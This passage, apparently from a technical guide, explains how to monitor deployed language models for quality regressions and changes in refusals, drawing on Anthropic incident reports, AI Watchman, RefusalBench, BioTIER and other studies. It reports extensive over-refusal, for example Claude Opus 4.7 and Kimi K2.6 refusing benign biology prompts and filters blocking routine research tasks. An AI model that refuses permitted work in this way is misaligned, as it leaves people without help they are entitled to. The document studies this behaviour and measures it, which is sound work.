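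Any operator using the affected models could have checked replies for unexpected characters, which could have caught the corrupted output early. Suppose one reply in 10,000 normally contains an unexpected writing system, and a fault raises this to one in 1,000. In 100,000 replies, the count rises from 10 to 100, while the average length hardly changes. Anthropic now tests for such characters before deploying changes. These tests would not have helped detect misrouted requests, because the replies to those requests had no such obvious sign of a fault.

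### Why it took weeks to find the faults

Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. When the company confirmed the fault in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models are common and often unfounded. Many users saw nothing wrong, and the others described different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

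Anthropic did not catch the problem with its standard tests, spot checks and small trial releases. It says this was because the test results were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed after a bad token.

A rough calculation shows how easily an average can hide a small share of bad replies. Suppose a model completes 90% of tasks normally and 60% when requests go to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate falls from 90% to about 89.8%. Nobody would notice this in a 1,000-question test, because chance alone shifts the result by about one percentage point. The test would need more than 60,000 questions for the fall to be twice the size of the random error. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the rate would have fallen to about 85%, which a 1,000-question test run during that hour would have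 detected. If the engineers had tested the two kinds of server separately, 100 questions for each would have been enough.

The fault affected a far larger share of users than the 0.8% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If the share of misrouted requests had stayed at 0.8% and each request had been routed independently, a user would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after 45 requests. But the share rose, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated bad replies while most had no trouble.

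In response, Anthropic developed tests that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Tests run elsewhere can miss a routing fault because they may never pass through the faulty routing. Anthropic also promised better tools for investigating users' complaints while protecting their privacy.

Bajaj (2026) uses the term "evaluation blindness", also the paper's title, for failures in which every measurement still looks normal. Bajaj counts 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as failures of this kind. Public incidents are not a random sample, so the true share could be quite different. One study Bajaj cites found that accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of a system's outputs fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level, a drop that an operator checking only accuracy would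 have missed.

### A similar case in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic explained another decline in quality, in Claude Code and two related products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again names three causes. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own tests again did not reproduce the problems at first.

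On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting too long. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. Counting reasoning tokens would have revealed the change to anyone who didn't know about it. Because the change affected most users, even the average count should have fallen.

A bug introduced on 26 March was harder to find. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software deleted Claude's old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, instead of once as intended. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Sessions without a long break were unaffected, so a check would have had to look at resumed sessions separately. Another sign was that some users reached their usage limits unusually fast, which Anthropic believes happened because the deletions prevented the software from reusing stored input.

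The last change was a length limit. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that asked for at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. A length check would only have confirmed that replies were getting shorter, as intended. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and removes lines one at a time to measure each one's effect.

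## AI Watchman: counting refusals over time

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, by Yunlang Dai, Emma Lurie, Danaé Metaxa and Sorelle Friedler, describes AI Watchman, a public system for monitoring refusals, and reports its results from the summer of 2025. The system sends the same requests repeatedly and looks for changes in refusals. People outside a company have to work this way because they see only the model's replies, whereas Anthropic's engineers know what has changed when they remove a line from Claude Code's system prompt to measure its effect.

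### Asking models to repeat Wikipedia

The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched the 421 topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. About every two weeks, AI Watchman sends the pages to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot and asks them to repeat the text. It sends DeepSeek each page in English and in Chinese. Once a week, it also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that labels text as violent, hateful and so on.

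Unlike the shop, the researchers know the right reply in advance, because it is the page itself. Encyclopedia articles rarely contain anything dangerous, so most refusals to repeat them are probably over-refusals. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models handle dangerous requests.

### Phrases, error codes and excuses about length

To recognise refusals, the researchers collected the phrases each model used to refuse in the first run. GPT-4.1's list includes "I'm sorry, but" and "I can't repeat", and DeepSeek's includes "beyond my current scope". Other refusals arrived as errors. DeepSeek often returned error code 400 with the message "Content Exists Risk" and labelled the request invalid, although its format was correct. GPT-5 also sometimes returned a 400 error that OpenAI's documentation did not list. An operator who treats every such error as a programming mistake would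 miss these refusals.

The lists caught every refusal in the first run because the researchers had built them from that run. They may miss later refusals, since models change their wording. GPT-5 needed an almost entirely new list. An operator who kept the GPT-4.1 list after switching to GPT-5 would have seen the refusal count fall partly because the list no longer matched the wording of the refusals.

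In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of 166 refusals cited the length of the text. Since 15 August 2025, AI Watchman has cut pages refused for length to their first 19,000 characters, about the median length, and resubmitted them. GPT-4.1 accepted some of the shortened pages and refused others again, still citing length. AI Watchman counts the pages refused twice as refusals.

GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", with the explanation that the text was too long and complex. The researchers doubt that length was the real reason, since their data contain more than 380 cases in which the model repeated a longer page. An operator who wants to count only refusals on policy or safety grounds has to decide whether to believe such explanations. In the first run, the count would have been either 166 or 63, depending on that decision alone.

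### How well software recognises refusals

Searching for refusal phrases can miss refusals and flag ordinary answers. If a customer asks the shop's assistant for a stranger's address, it might reply, "Other customers' addresses are private, but I can look up your own order." This is a refusal, but it contains none of the usual phrases. The reply "I'm sorry your parcel is late. It should arrive on Thursday" answers the question, but many phrase lists would flag it for "I'm sorry". *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) has the same problem because its list of refusal phrases includes "can't", which is also in the title of a Puff Daddy song that one of its test questions asks about.

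LangKit, a monitoring library described in WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Modules*, compares the meaning of each reply with that of stored refusals. A small model turns every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If *r* is the embedding of the reply and *e*ᵢ is the embedding of stored refusal *i*, the score is

score = maxᵢ (*r* · *e*ᵢ) / (|*r*| |*e*ᵢ|)

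The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96. Because only the highest similarity counts, one stored refusal about private addresses could be enough to recognise the shop's example. But a sympathetic answer about a lost parcel may also resemble a stored apology. The documentation gives neither a threshold nor an error rate, so the shop would have to work out both from replies its staff have labelled.

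Trained classifiers learn to recognise refusals from many labelled examples, while judge models follow written instructions. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares both methods with a phrase list, using 200 replies that 32 models gave to requests for toxic proteins. Two people labelled the replies, settled their disagreements by discussion, and counted 94 refusals and 106 answers.

| Method | Refusals missed, of 94 | Answers counted as refusals, of 106 | Total counted as refusals |
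|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 phrases | 41 | 4 | 57 |
| GPT-4o as judge model | 10 | 2 | 86 |
| Small Mistral model trained for the task | 7 | 13 | 100 |

The two people initially agreed on only 90.5% of the replies, so no method could have matched the labels perfectly. The trained model made 20 mistakes, but its total is close to the true 94 because its two kinds of error partly cancelled out.

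They would not cancel out in the shop, where refusals are rare. Let *r* be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that a method catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of answers it wrongly counts as refusals. Then

counted rate = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

If the assistant refuses 20 of 1,000 requests and the error rates are the same as in the table, the phrase list would count about 48 refusals, GPT-4o 36 and the trained model 139. The real errors would probably be smaller, because answers about deliveries should be easier to recognise than answers about proteins. The ranking of the three methods still changes, because the false positive rate matters most when refusals are rare.

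The operator can also solve the formula for the true rate:

*r* = (counted rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the phrase list, a counted rate of 4.8% gives a true rate of about 2%. This estimate depends heavily on *f*, which is based on only four wrongly counted answers. If *f* were 3% instead of 3.8%, the same count would give a true rate of 3.4%. Changes are also harder to see, because if the true rate halved from 2% to 1%, the counted rate would fall only from 4.8% to 4.3%.

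How many refusals a phrase list misses depends on the replies. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a phrase list recognised 36% of the refusals among 50 replies to harmful requests, and a safety classifier recognised 84%. The gap is much smaller in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses replies to the 450 questions in the XSTest benchmark. A phrase list matched the human consensus on 90.0% of replies, and the classifier WildGuard matched it on 96.3%. WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5% when replies that divided the annotators were included. Many of the disputed replies asked for clarification or offered only partial help.

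*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rules identified 24.5% of a set of replies as refusals, while a trained classifier identified 29.5%. Human annotators reviewed 100 replies on which the two methods disagreed and judged 98 of them to be refusals, so the classifier's figure was probably closer to the truth.

Two counts can differ partly because their methods measure different things. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent jailbreak prompts to 79 models. A phrase list counted 51.3% of the replies as successful attacks because they contained no refusal phrase. A judge model, which checked whether each reply gave substantive help, counted only 22.6%. The two methods still ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. A phrase list may therefore be good enough for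 comparing models even when its absolute rates are badly wrong.

Phrase lists also cost almost nothing to run and give the same result every time. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses one to measure over-refusal partly for these reasons. It also tried Llama Guard, which found fewer refusals than the phrase list in every fine-tuned model. This is understandable, since Llama Guard was built to detect harmful content and a polite refusal is as harmless as a polite answer.

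The shop could run a phrase list on every reply and have a judge model check a random sample, then use that sample to estimate *s* and *f*. It may also need to adapt the list or train its own classifier, as *Measuring What Matters* (2025) suggests for chatbots with their own ways of refusing.

### Refusal rates from 1.2% to 3.9%

| | All pages | Sensitive topics in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
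| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |

DeepSeek's overall rates are close to the moderation endpoint's, but its refusals are concentrated on topics that are sensitive in China. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the endpoint's flags. For example, it flagged a passage about Joe Biden's family that described a fatal car accident.

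GPT-5's low refusal rate fits OpenAI's announcement that the model would refuse less often than its predecessors. AI Watchman counts only explicit refusals, so GPT-5 may not have repeated all the other pages in full.

Between late June and mid-August, DeepSeek's refusal rate in English stayed between 2.49% and 2.60% in five full runs. On 29 August it was 4.66%, but that run covered only 1,480 of the usual 3,774 entries (some pages belong to several topics, so there are more entries than pages). It contained 69 refusals, compared with 94 to 98 in a full run, so it probably covered an unusually large share of the sensitive pages. An operator whose nightly probes stop halfway could mistake a similar jump for a change in policy, and should compare only requests that both runs completed.

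### Israel and abortion

GPT-4.1 refused 20% of the pages on Israel's global image on 18 August and 60% on 1 September. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such increase. The researchers chose ten pages per topic and later removed some irrelevant ones, so the increase is at most four pages. The 18 August run was also incomplete, so the 20% figure may be based on even fewer pages.

GPT-5 refused no abortion pages until the week of 2 September, when it refused "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Its replies cited dangerous procedural details and dosages as reasons for refusing. About a week later, GPT-4.1 refused three of the abortion pages.

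A model may refuse the same page on one occasion and repeat it on another, so the researchers sent GPT-4.1 four pages 100 times each:

| Page | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | 0 |

In the other 12 attempts at "Abortion", the model neither repeated the page nor openly refused. It had never refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular runs. If the chance of refusal had already been 75% then, two runs without a refusal would have happened only about one time in 16. Dai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 had probably begun to refuse more of the abortion pages. They cannot say by how much because they do not have 100 attempts from before the change.

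The cause is much less certain. The researchers note that a Texas bill allowing lawsuits against distributors of abortion medication was in the news and passed on 3 September. The rise in refusals about Israel coincided with Gaza ceasefire negotiations. OpenAI announced no policy change on either subject, and the researchers call their explanation for the abortion refusals speculation. With 52 topic categories and several models, a few sudden jumps are likely even without a policy change, and a news story that fits is usually easy to find.

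Repeating requests helps separate real changes from chance, but it can be expensive. One round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. Sending every page 100 times would multiply these costs by 100. Sending only 30 suspicious pages 100 times each would take 3,000 requests, fewer than one normal round.

### Limited answers instead of refusals

Some replies neither repeated the page nor declined to do so. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead wrote that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". Other models gave a summary, left out passages, or began to repeat the text and then stopped with an offer to continue. AI Watchman does not count these non-explicit refusals. The researchers developed classifiers for them but left the classifiers out of the regular system because checking the results by hand took too long.

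In this experiment, a program could look for such replies by measuring how much of the original page is missing. The shop could do the same only for probes with a fixed correct answer. For open questions, it would need a judge model with clear rules. *Refusal Steering* (2025), which studies how Chinese models avoid political questions by changing the subject or omitting information, gives its judge model twelve categories of refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a vague reply without substance as a refusal and a warning followed by the requested content as an answer.

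OpenAI now trains models to give limited answers. Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (August 2025) describes a training method that rewards helpful replies and penalises unsafe ones according to how severe the harm would be. The model can earn some of the reward for helpfulness by offering a safe alternative. Asked about a dangerous procedure, it might explain the general principle but leave out the steps someone would need to carry it out. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained in this way, was safer and more helpful than its earlier model o3 on requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

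Suppose the shop's assistant declines 48 of the 50 nightly probes that it should decline. After an update, it declines 28 and gives safe but limited answers to 20. The refusal rate has fallen from 96% to 56% without any jailbreak, and the assistant may not have revealed anything it previously withheld. To notice this, the shop would need to count full answers, limited answers and refusals separately. It would also need to check whether the limited answers are safe, since a reply to a successful jailbreak can begin with a warning.

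Such changes may become more common. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its method doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but makes the refusals more constructive. A phrase list could miss these refusals too if they no longer contain an apology.

### How refusals reach the operator in 2026

Providers also mark some refusals in a form that software can read directly, such as OpenAI's "refusal" field. Anthropic lists three forms in which a refusal can arrive, and automatic retries with another model add a fourth case:

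| What happens | What the operator's software receives |
|---|---|
| A safety classifier intervenes | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal" |
| The input fails a validation check | Error code 400 |
| The model itself declines | Ordinary text |
| Another Claude model answers after a refusal | An ordinary answer and a record of both attempts |

Counting refusals by stop reason misses those the model writes itself, but it needs no phrase list or judge model. The response usually includes the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", so the operator can see whether a rise in refusals comes from one subject. In batch jobs, Anthropic lists refused requests as "succeeded", so a report of failed requests would not include them.

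Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes automatic retries, which can make refusals almost disappear from such a count. An operator can have the API pass a refused request to a second Claude model. If that model answers, the response has a normal stop reason, and the original refusal appears only in the record of attempts. For about an hour afterward, later messages in the same conversation may go straight to the second model, and then there is no refusal to record. If the second model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so the counted refusal rate can rise on a busy day with no change in either model.

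Different tools also use different names for the same event. Inspect, a model-testing program from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a refusal by Claude's safety classifier as "content_filter". An operator who combines logs from several tools has to convert these names to a common label before counting refusals.

Empty replies are also hard to classify. Helm and colleagues counted them as refusals, which is reasonable when every request is an attack. But Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that Claude can also return an empty reply with a normal stop reason because of how an application formats tool results. In the shop, an empty reply would more likely be a software fault than a refusal.

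### The same model on the web and through the API

Even an accurate refusal count may apply only to the interface where it was measured. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument about ethnic groups and migration from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 attempts on Anthropic's website. Through the API, the same version scored the argument 25 in all 20 attempts.

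GPT-5.1 Chat did the reverse, refusing through the API in 6 of 20 attempts in November and 3 of 20 in February, but never on the web. The researchers had set the API's temperature to zero, so the variation did not come from the usual random choice of tokens. They do not know why the web and API results differed, but the websites may add instructions or use separate safety filters. The study used only one such argument, so it can't show how common these differences are, but chance cannot explain 15 refusals out of 15 against none out of 20.

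The shop should therefore run its probes through the same API route and with the same system prompt as its customers' requests, and record the route and prompt with every result. It should also record the language. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek about Taiwan in February 2025, it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but answered in Russian.

AI Watchman has no direct access to the ChatGPT website, so it estimates what the site's users see by counting a page as refused if either the GPT model or the moderation endpoint rejects it. This estimate leaves out any effect of the instructions that OpenAI gives the model on the website.

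## RefusalBench: why the refusal rate alone misjudges a model

An accurate refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refused the right requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tested 19 models on the same biology prompts at three levels of risk. The models with the highest refusal rates were often not the best at telling risky requests from harmless ones.

### The same task in three risk tiers

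The benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in a group set the same kind of protein-design task for different proteins, and the protein determines the risk tier. Benign prompts use human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Borderline prompts use proteins from organisms that require a high-security laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. Dual-use prompts use proteins that come from organisms under the strictest US controls or laboratory rules, or that a protein database marks as toxins. "Dual-use" means the same research could help or harm people.

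Each model received every prompt five times, with a short, neutral system prompt. Three judge models sorted the replies into full help, partial help with caveats, indirect refusals (which deal with a different or narrower task), direct refusals and unusable replies. The strict refusal rate counts direct and indirect refusals.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
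| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 74.6% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

### Youden's J

The last column comes from medicine, where it measures how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones. For refusals,

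*J* = refusal rate on requests that should be refused − refusal rate on requests that should be answered

A model that refuses exactly the requests it should refuse scores 1. A model that refuses requests it should answer just as often as requests it should refuse scores 0, whatever its overall refusal rate. A negative score means it refuses the wrong kind more often.

Suppose the shop tries two models on its nightly probe set of 50 requests that the assistant should decline and 150 ordinary questions. Both models refuse 60 of the 200 requests, or 30%. The first refuses 15 of the 50 and 45 of the 150, which is 30% of each, so its *J* is 0. The second refuses 38 of the 50 and 22 of the 150, or 76% and 15%, so its *J* is about 0.61. The first model answers 35 requests that it should decline, and the second answers 12.

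Weidener and colleagues treated the dual-use prompts as those a model should refuse and the benign ones as those it should answer. Grok 4.20 ranked first by *J*, at 0.787, but only seventh by refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, but it also refused 91.5% of the benign prompts.

All five researchers work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company in this field, and had encountered such uneven refusals in practice, so they may have an interest in models that refuse less. They published the 141 prompts and their code, so others can repeat the test. Small differences in *J* mean little with only 47 prompts per tier. If each model responds to a given prompt the same way in all five trials, Grok's lead of 0.11 over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is only slightly larger than its standard error.

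### Twenty-three new refusals in Claude Opus 4.7

The benchmark included three successive versions of Claude Opus. Going by the majority of the five trials, versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same prompts. Version 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, of which 21 were benign and two were borderline.

The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, but *J* fell from 0.67 to 0.23 because the refusal rate on benign prompts more than doubled. The earlier versions had already refused every dual-use prompt, so the new one couldn't improve on that. An operator who looked only at the overall refusal rate might have welcomed the rise as a safety improvement.

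The next update partly reversed this. On Applied Scientific Intelligence's live *RefusalBench* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 refuses 57% of the benign prompts and still refuses all the dual-use ones. Its overall refusal rate is 83%, down from 91%. The company had to replace two of its three judges before this test. The change probably made little difference, because in a smaller test Anthropic's filter had blocked most of the requests that Claude refused, so the judges never had to classify them.

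Refusals can also change only on the harmful side. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, wrote 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse to the general public and 144 that it should answer. They tested four models in May and again on 2 July:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, May | Harmful prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
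| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

The refusal rates on harmless prompts moved by no more than about two percentage points, and the model names had not changed. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by SecureBio, the organisation behind the benchmark, attributes the shifts to changes in the safeguards around the models. In Gemini's case, a filter outside the model had begun to issue nearly all the refusals.

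An operator who tracks only the total refusal rate couldn't tell GPT-5.5's change from the change between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In a probe set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the total would fall by about 7 points for GPT-5.5 and about 10 for Opus, even though GPT-5.5 had begun to answer more harmful requests and Opus only more harmless ones. The shop should therefore record one refusal rate for the 50 requests that its assistant should decline and another for the 150 ordinary questions. The refusal rate in live traffic combines the two in proportions that the shop doesn't know exactly.

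### Which requests should a model refuse?

*J* also depends on which requests someone has decided are harmful. RefusalBench's tiers are based on lists of organisms and toxins, not on how much harm an answer could do. Its dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose, since scientists often have to study a pathogen's proteins to treat the disease it causes. Someone who thinks a model should help with such work would count Claude's 100% refusal rate in the dual-use tier as over-refusal.

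Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and kept the texts private. Eight models refused at least 95% of the attempts, while three refused only one attempt in 75. When these prompts replace the dual-use tier, Gemini 3.1 Pro's *J* rises from 0.13 to 0.92, moving it from eighth place to second, and GPT-5.4 Mini drops from fifth to 16th. Gemini refuses openly dangerous requests but rarely refuses research on dangerous organisms, and whether that is a fault depends on the operator's policy. Grok 4.20 ranks first with either set of prompts. The leaderboard uses the second version of *J*, so its figures differ from those in the table above.

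Marshall and colleagues sorted their prompts by the risk of the information requested. For two models, their data give values similar to the first version of *J*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the harmful prompts and 23.7% of the harmless ones, a difference of 0.73, and Grok 4.20's May results give between 0.75 and 0.78. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the data give about 0.45, compared with 0.13 and 0.92 in RefusalBench. Most of the harmless prompts that Claude refused bordered on dangerous subjects, so these results don't show that it refuses ordinary biology questions equally often.

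### Help with a warning attached

A yes-or-no count also misses partial answers, which were also hard to count in AI Watchman. Nine of the 18 frontier models in RefusalBench (all except Llama) refused fewer than half of the dual-use attempts but gave partial, hedged help in at least 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help in 64.3%, refused 17.0% and helped fully in 16.2%. DeepSeek R1 refused none and gave partial help in 36.2%.

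These replies could be dangerous instructions with a disclaimer or harmless background information, and Weidener and colleagues have not yet analysed which they are. Only 32.4% cited safety, misuse or biosecurity as a reason for holding back. Marshall and colleagues avoided this middle category by counting every reply that contained the requested content as an answer and the rest as refusals.

RefusalBench's judges usually agreed. All three chose different labels for only 257 of 12,684 replies, and nearly all of those disagreements were about the type of refusal. But one judge can badly distort a count. In a smaller test with a partly different set of judges, one judge labelled 58% of its replies "unusable", although many contained long technical answers. When the researchers counted unusable replies as refusals, DeepSeek R1 seemed to refuse 93.3% of requests sent without a system prompt.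 When they did not count those replies as refusals, the rate was 15.0%.

That test also compared four system-prompt conditions on 36 of the prompts. Amazon Nova Pro refused nothing in three of the conditions, but refused 86.7% when the system prompt included an instruction to refuse when in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% in all four. The shop's own system prompt may change both refusal rates, so it can't take a model's *J* from a leaderboard.

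### Do models that over-refuse answer fewer harmful requests?

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, looked beyond biology. They tested 21 open-weight models on four public sets of prompts, covering subjects such as hate speech, and measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. These are some results from OR-Bench, a set designed to provoke over-refusal:

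| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata refused far more harmless prompts than Llama and still gave many more unsafe answers. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41, so a moderate trade-off remains possible. But Qwen's results show that a model can do well on both measures.

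*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that two similar rates rose and fell together. The benchmark gave AI agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks with a hazard concealed in the attached data. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the correlation between the refusal rates on the two kinds of task was 0.91. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, which would make its *J* negative. Most refusals came from providers' filters, which seem to have reacted to alarming words. The routine tasks contained many of these words, while the hazardous ones were worded to avoid them. In Al Hasan and Biswas's test, the harm was usually visible in the prompt, and a model could also avoid an unsafe answer without refusing. *Analyzing Grok 4.6 safeguards*, by LatchBio, which helped create the benchmark,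 reports that Grok 4.6 later achieved the best combined result, mainly through the model's own judgement rather than filters.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that refusal behaviour is stable within a model family, but their figures support this better for Qwen than for Llama. Llama-2-7B refused 6.6% of harmless prompts about demographic groups, Llama-3-8B refused 17.1% and Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6%. This variation and the Opus results are both reasons to test every new version.

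Over-refusal was also much easier to measure than harmful answers. The over-refusal rates measured by two judge models had a correlation of 0.99, but the unsafe-answer rates they measured had a correlation of only 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge found unsafe answers to 0.11% of the harmful prompts about demographic groups, and the other found them to 1.12%. An operator can therefore be fairly confident when one judge finds that a model has begun to refuse more harmless requests, but needs more than one judge to establish how often the model gives harmful help.

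### Why providers accept over-refusal in biology

*J* weights both kinds of mistake equally, but providers have reasons not to. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Its tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Harmful requests can also look like ordinary research, since making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen. Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic, so it set the filter to block even requests that were very likely harmless.

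The RefusalBench results show that which model has the better refusal policy depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 29.3 percentage points more of the benign prompts than Grok 4.20, while Grok failed to refuse 18.3% of the dual-use ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, Claude's policy is better if wrongly answering a request does more than 1.6 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one. If there are 1,000 benign requests for every dual-use one, wrongly answering has to do about 1,600 times as much harm. That is plausible if the answer could contribute to an epidemic, but not if it only repeats textbook information.

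SecureBio objects that strict safeguards on some models offer little protection while capable open-weight models answer freely. In Marshall and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 harmful prompts. They also cite a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant overall advantage in laboratory work. But Fable 5 is far more capable, so the trial can't establish whether it would give novices an advantage.

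In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter, and in the company's tests it then redirected about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. An operator who counted these redirections as refusals would have seen the refusal rate fall steeply, even though no one had jailbroken the model. The filter still redirects requests about dual-use research, such as virology and toxicology.

Providers are also beginning to make refusals depend on who is asking. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and offers vetted institutions a less restricted service. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the company trained that life-science model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and relies mainly on controlling who can use it. An operator serving both vetted researchers and the public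 would need a separate probe set for each group, because the model may need to answer some requests from researchers that it should refuse from the public.

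## The refusal-drop alarm: what a fall in refusals can show

Anthropic's retraining of Fable 5's biology filter would have set off an alarm for falling refusals. LLM Armor, the vendor that recommends watching for such falls, publishes a short program for detecting them. The program is only one vendor's example, but it is specific enough to check with arithmetic.

### The recipe and ordinary users

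LLM Armor makes a tool that searches source code for missing safeguards. Its program counts each session's requests and refusals in five-minute windows. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains one of five phrases, such as "I won't". Once a window has 20 requests, the program logs a warning whenever refusals make up less than 5% of the replies.

Suppose a model refuses 1% of ordinary requests, independently of one another. One refusal in 20 is exactly 5%, so at the 20th request the program warns only if there has been no refusal at all. The share of sessions in which that happens is

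0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

One refusal in 21 requests is less than 5%, so 98% of sessions have set off the alarm by the 21st request. The program then logs another warning at each request until the refusal rate reaches 5%.

Many models refuse more than 1% of requests, but that is rarely enough for this threshold to work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3%, 2.7% and 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chats with toxic prompts removed. Even at 4.3%, 42% of sessions would set off the alarm at request 20 and 77% by request 21. In the chat logs that Kireyev analysed, GPT-4.1 mini refused in 1.9% of its replies to general traffic, while Llama-2-13b-chat, a model from 2023, refused in 21.8%. At Llama's rate, only about 4% of sessions would set off the alarm by request 21. The threshold therefore suits a model that refuses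 about one request in five.

Most of the shop's customers would never reach the threshold of 20 requests in five minutes, because that means sending one every 15 seconds. Long sessions may also contain fewer refusals than short ones, even if the model treats everyone alike, because a refusal can make a user less likely to write again. It did so by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 groups of conversations that Kireyev could measure precisely.

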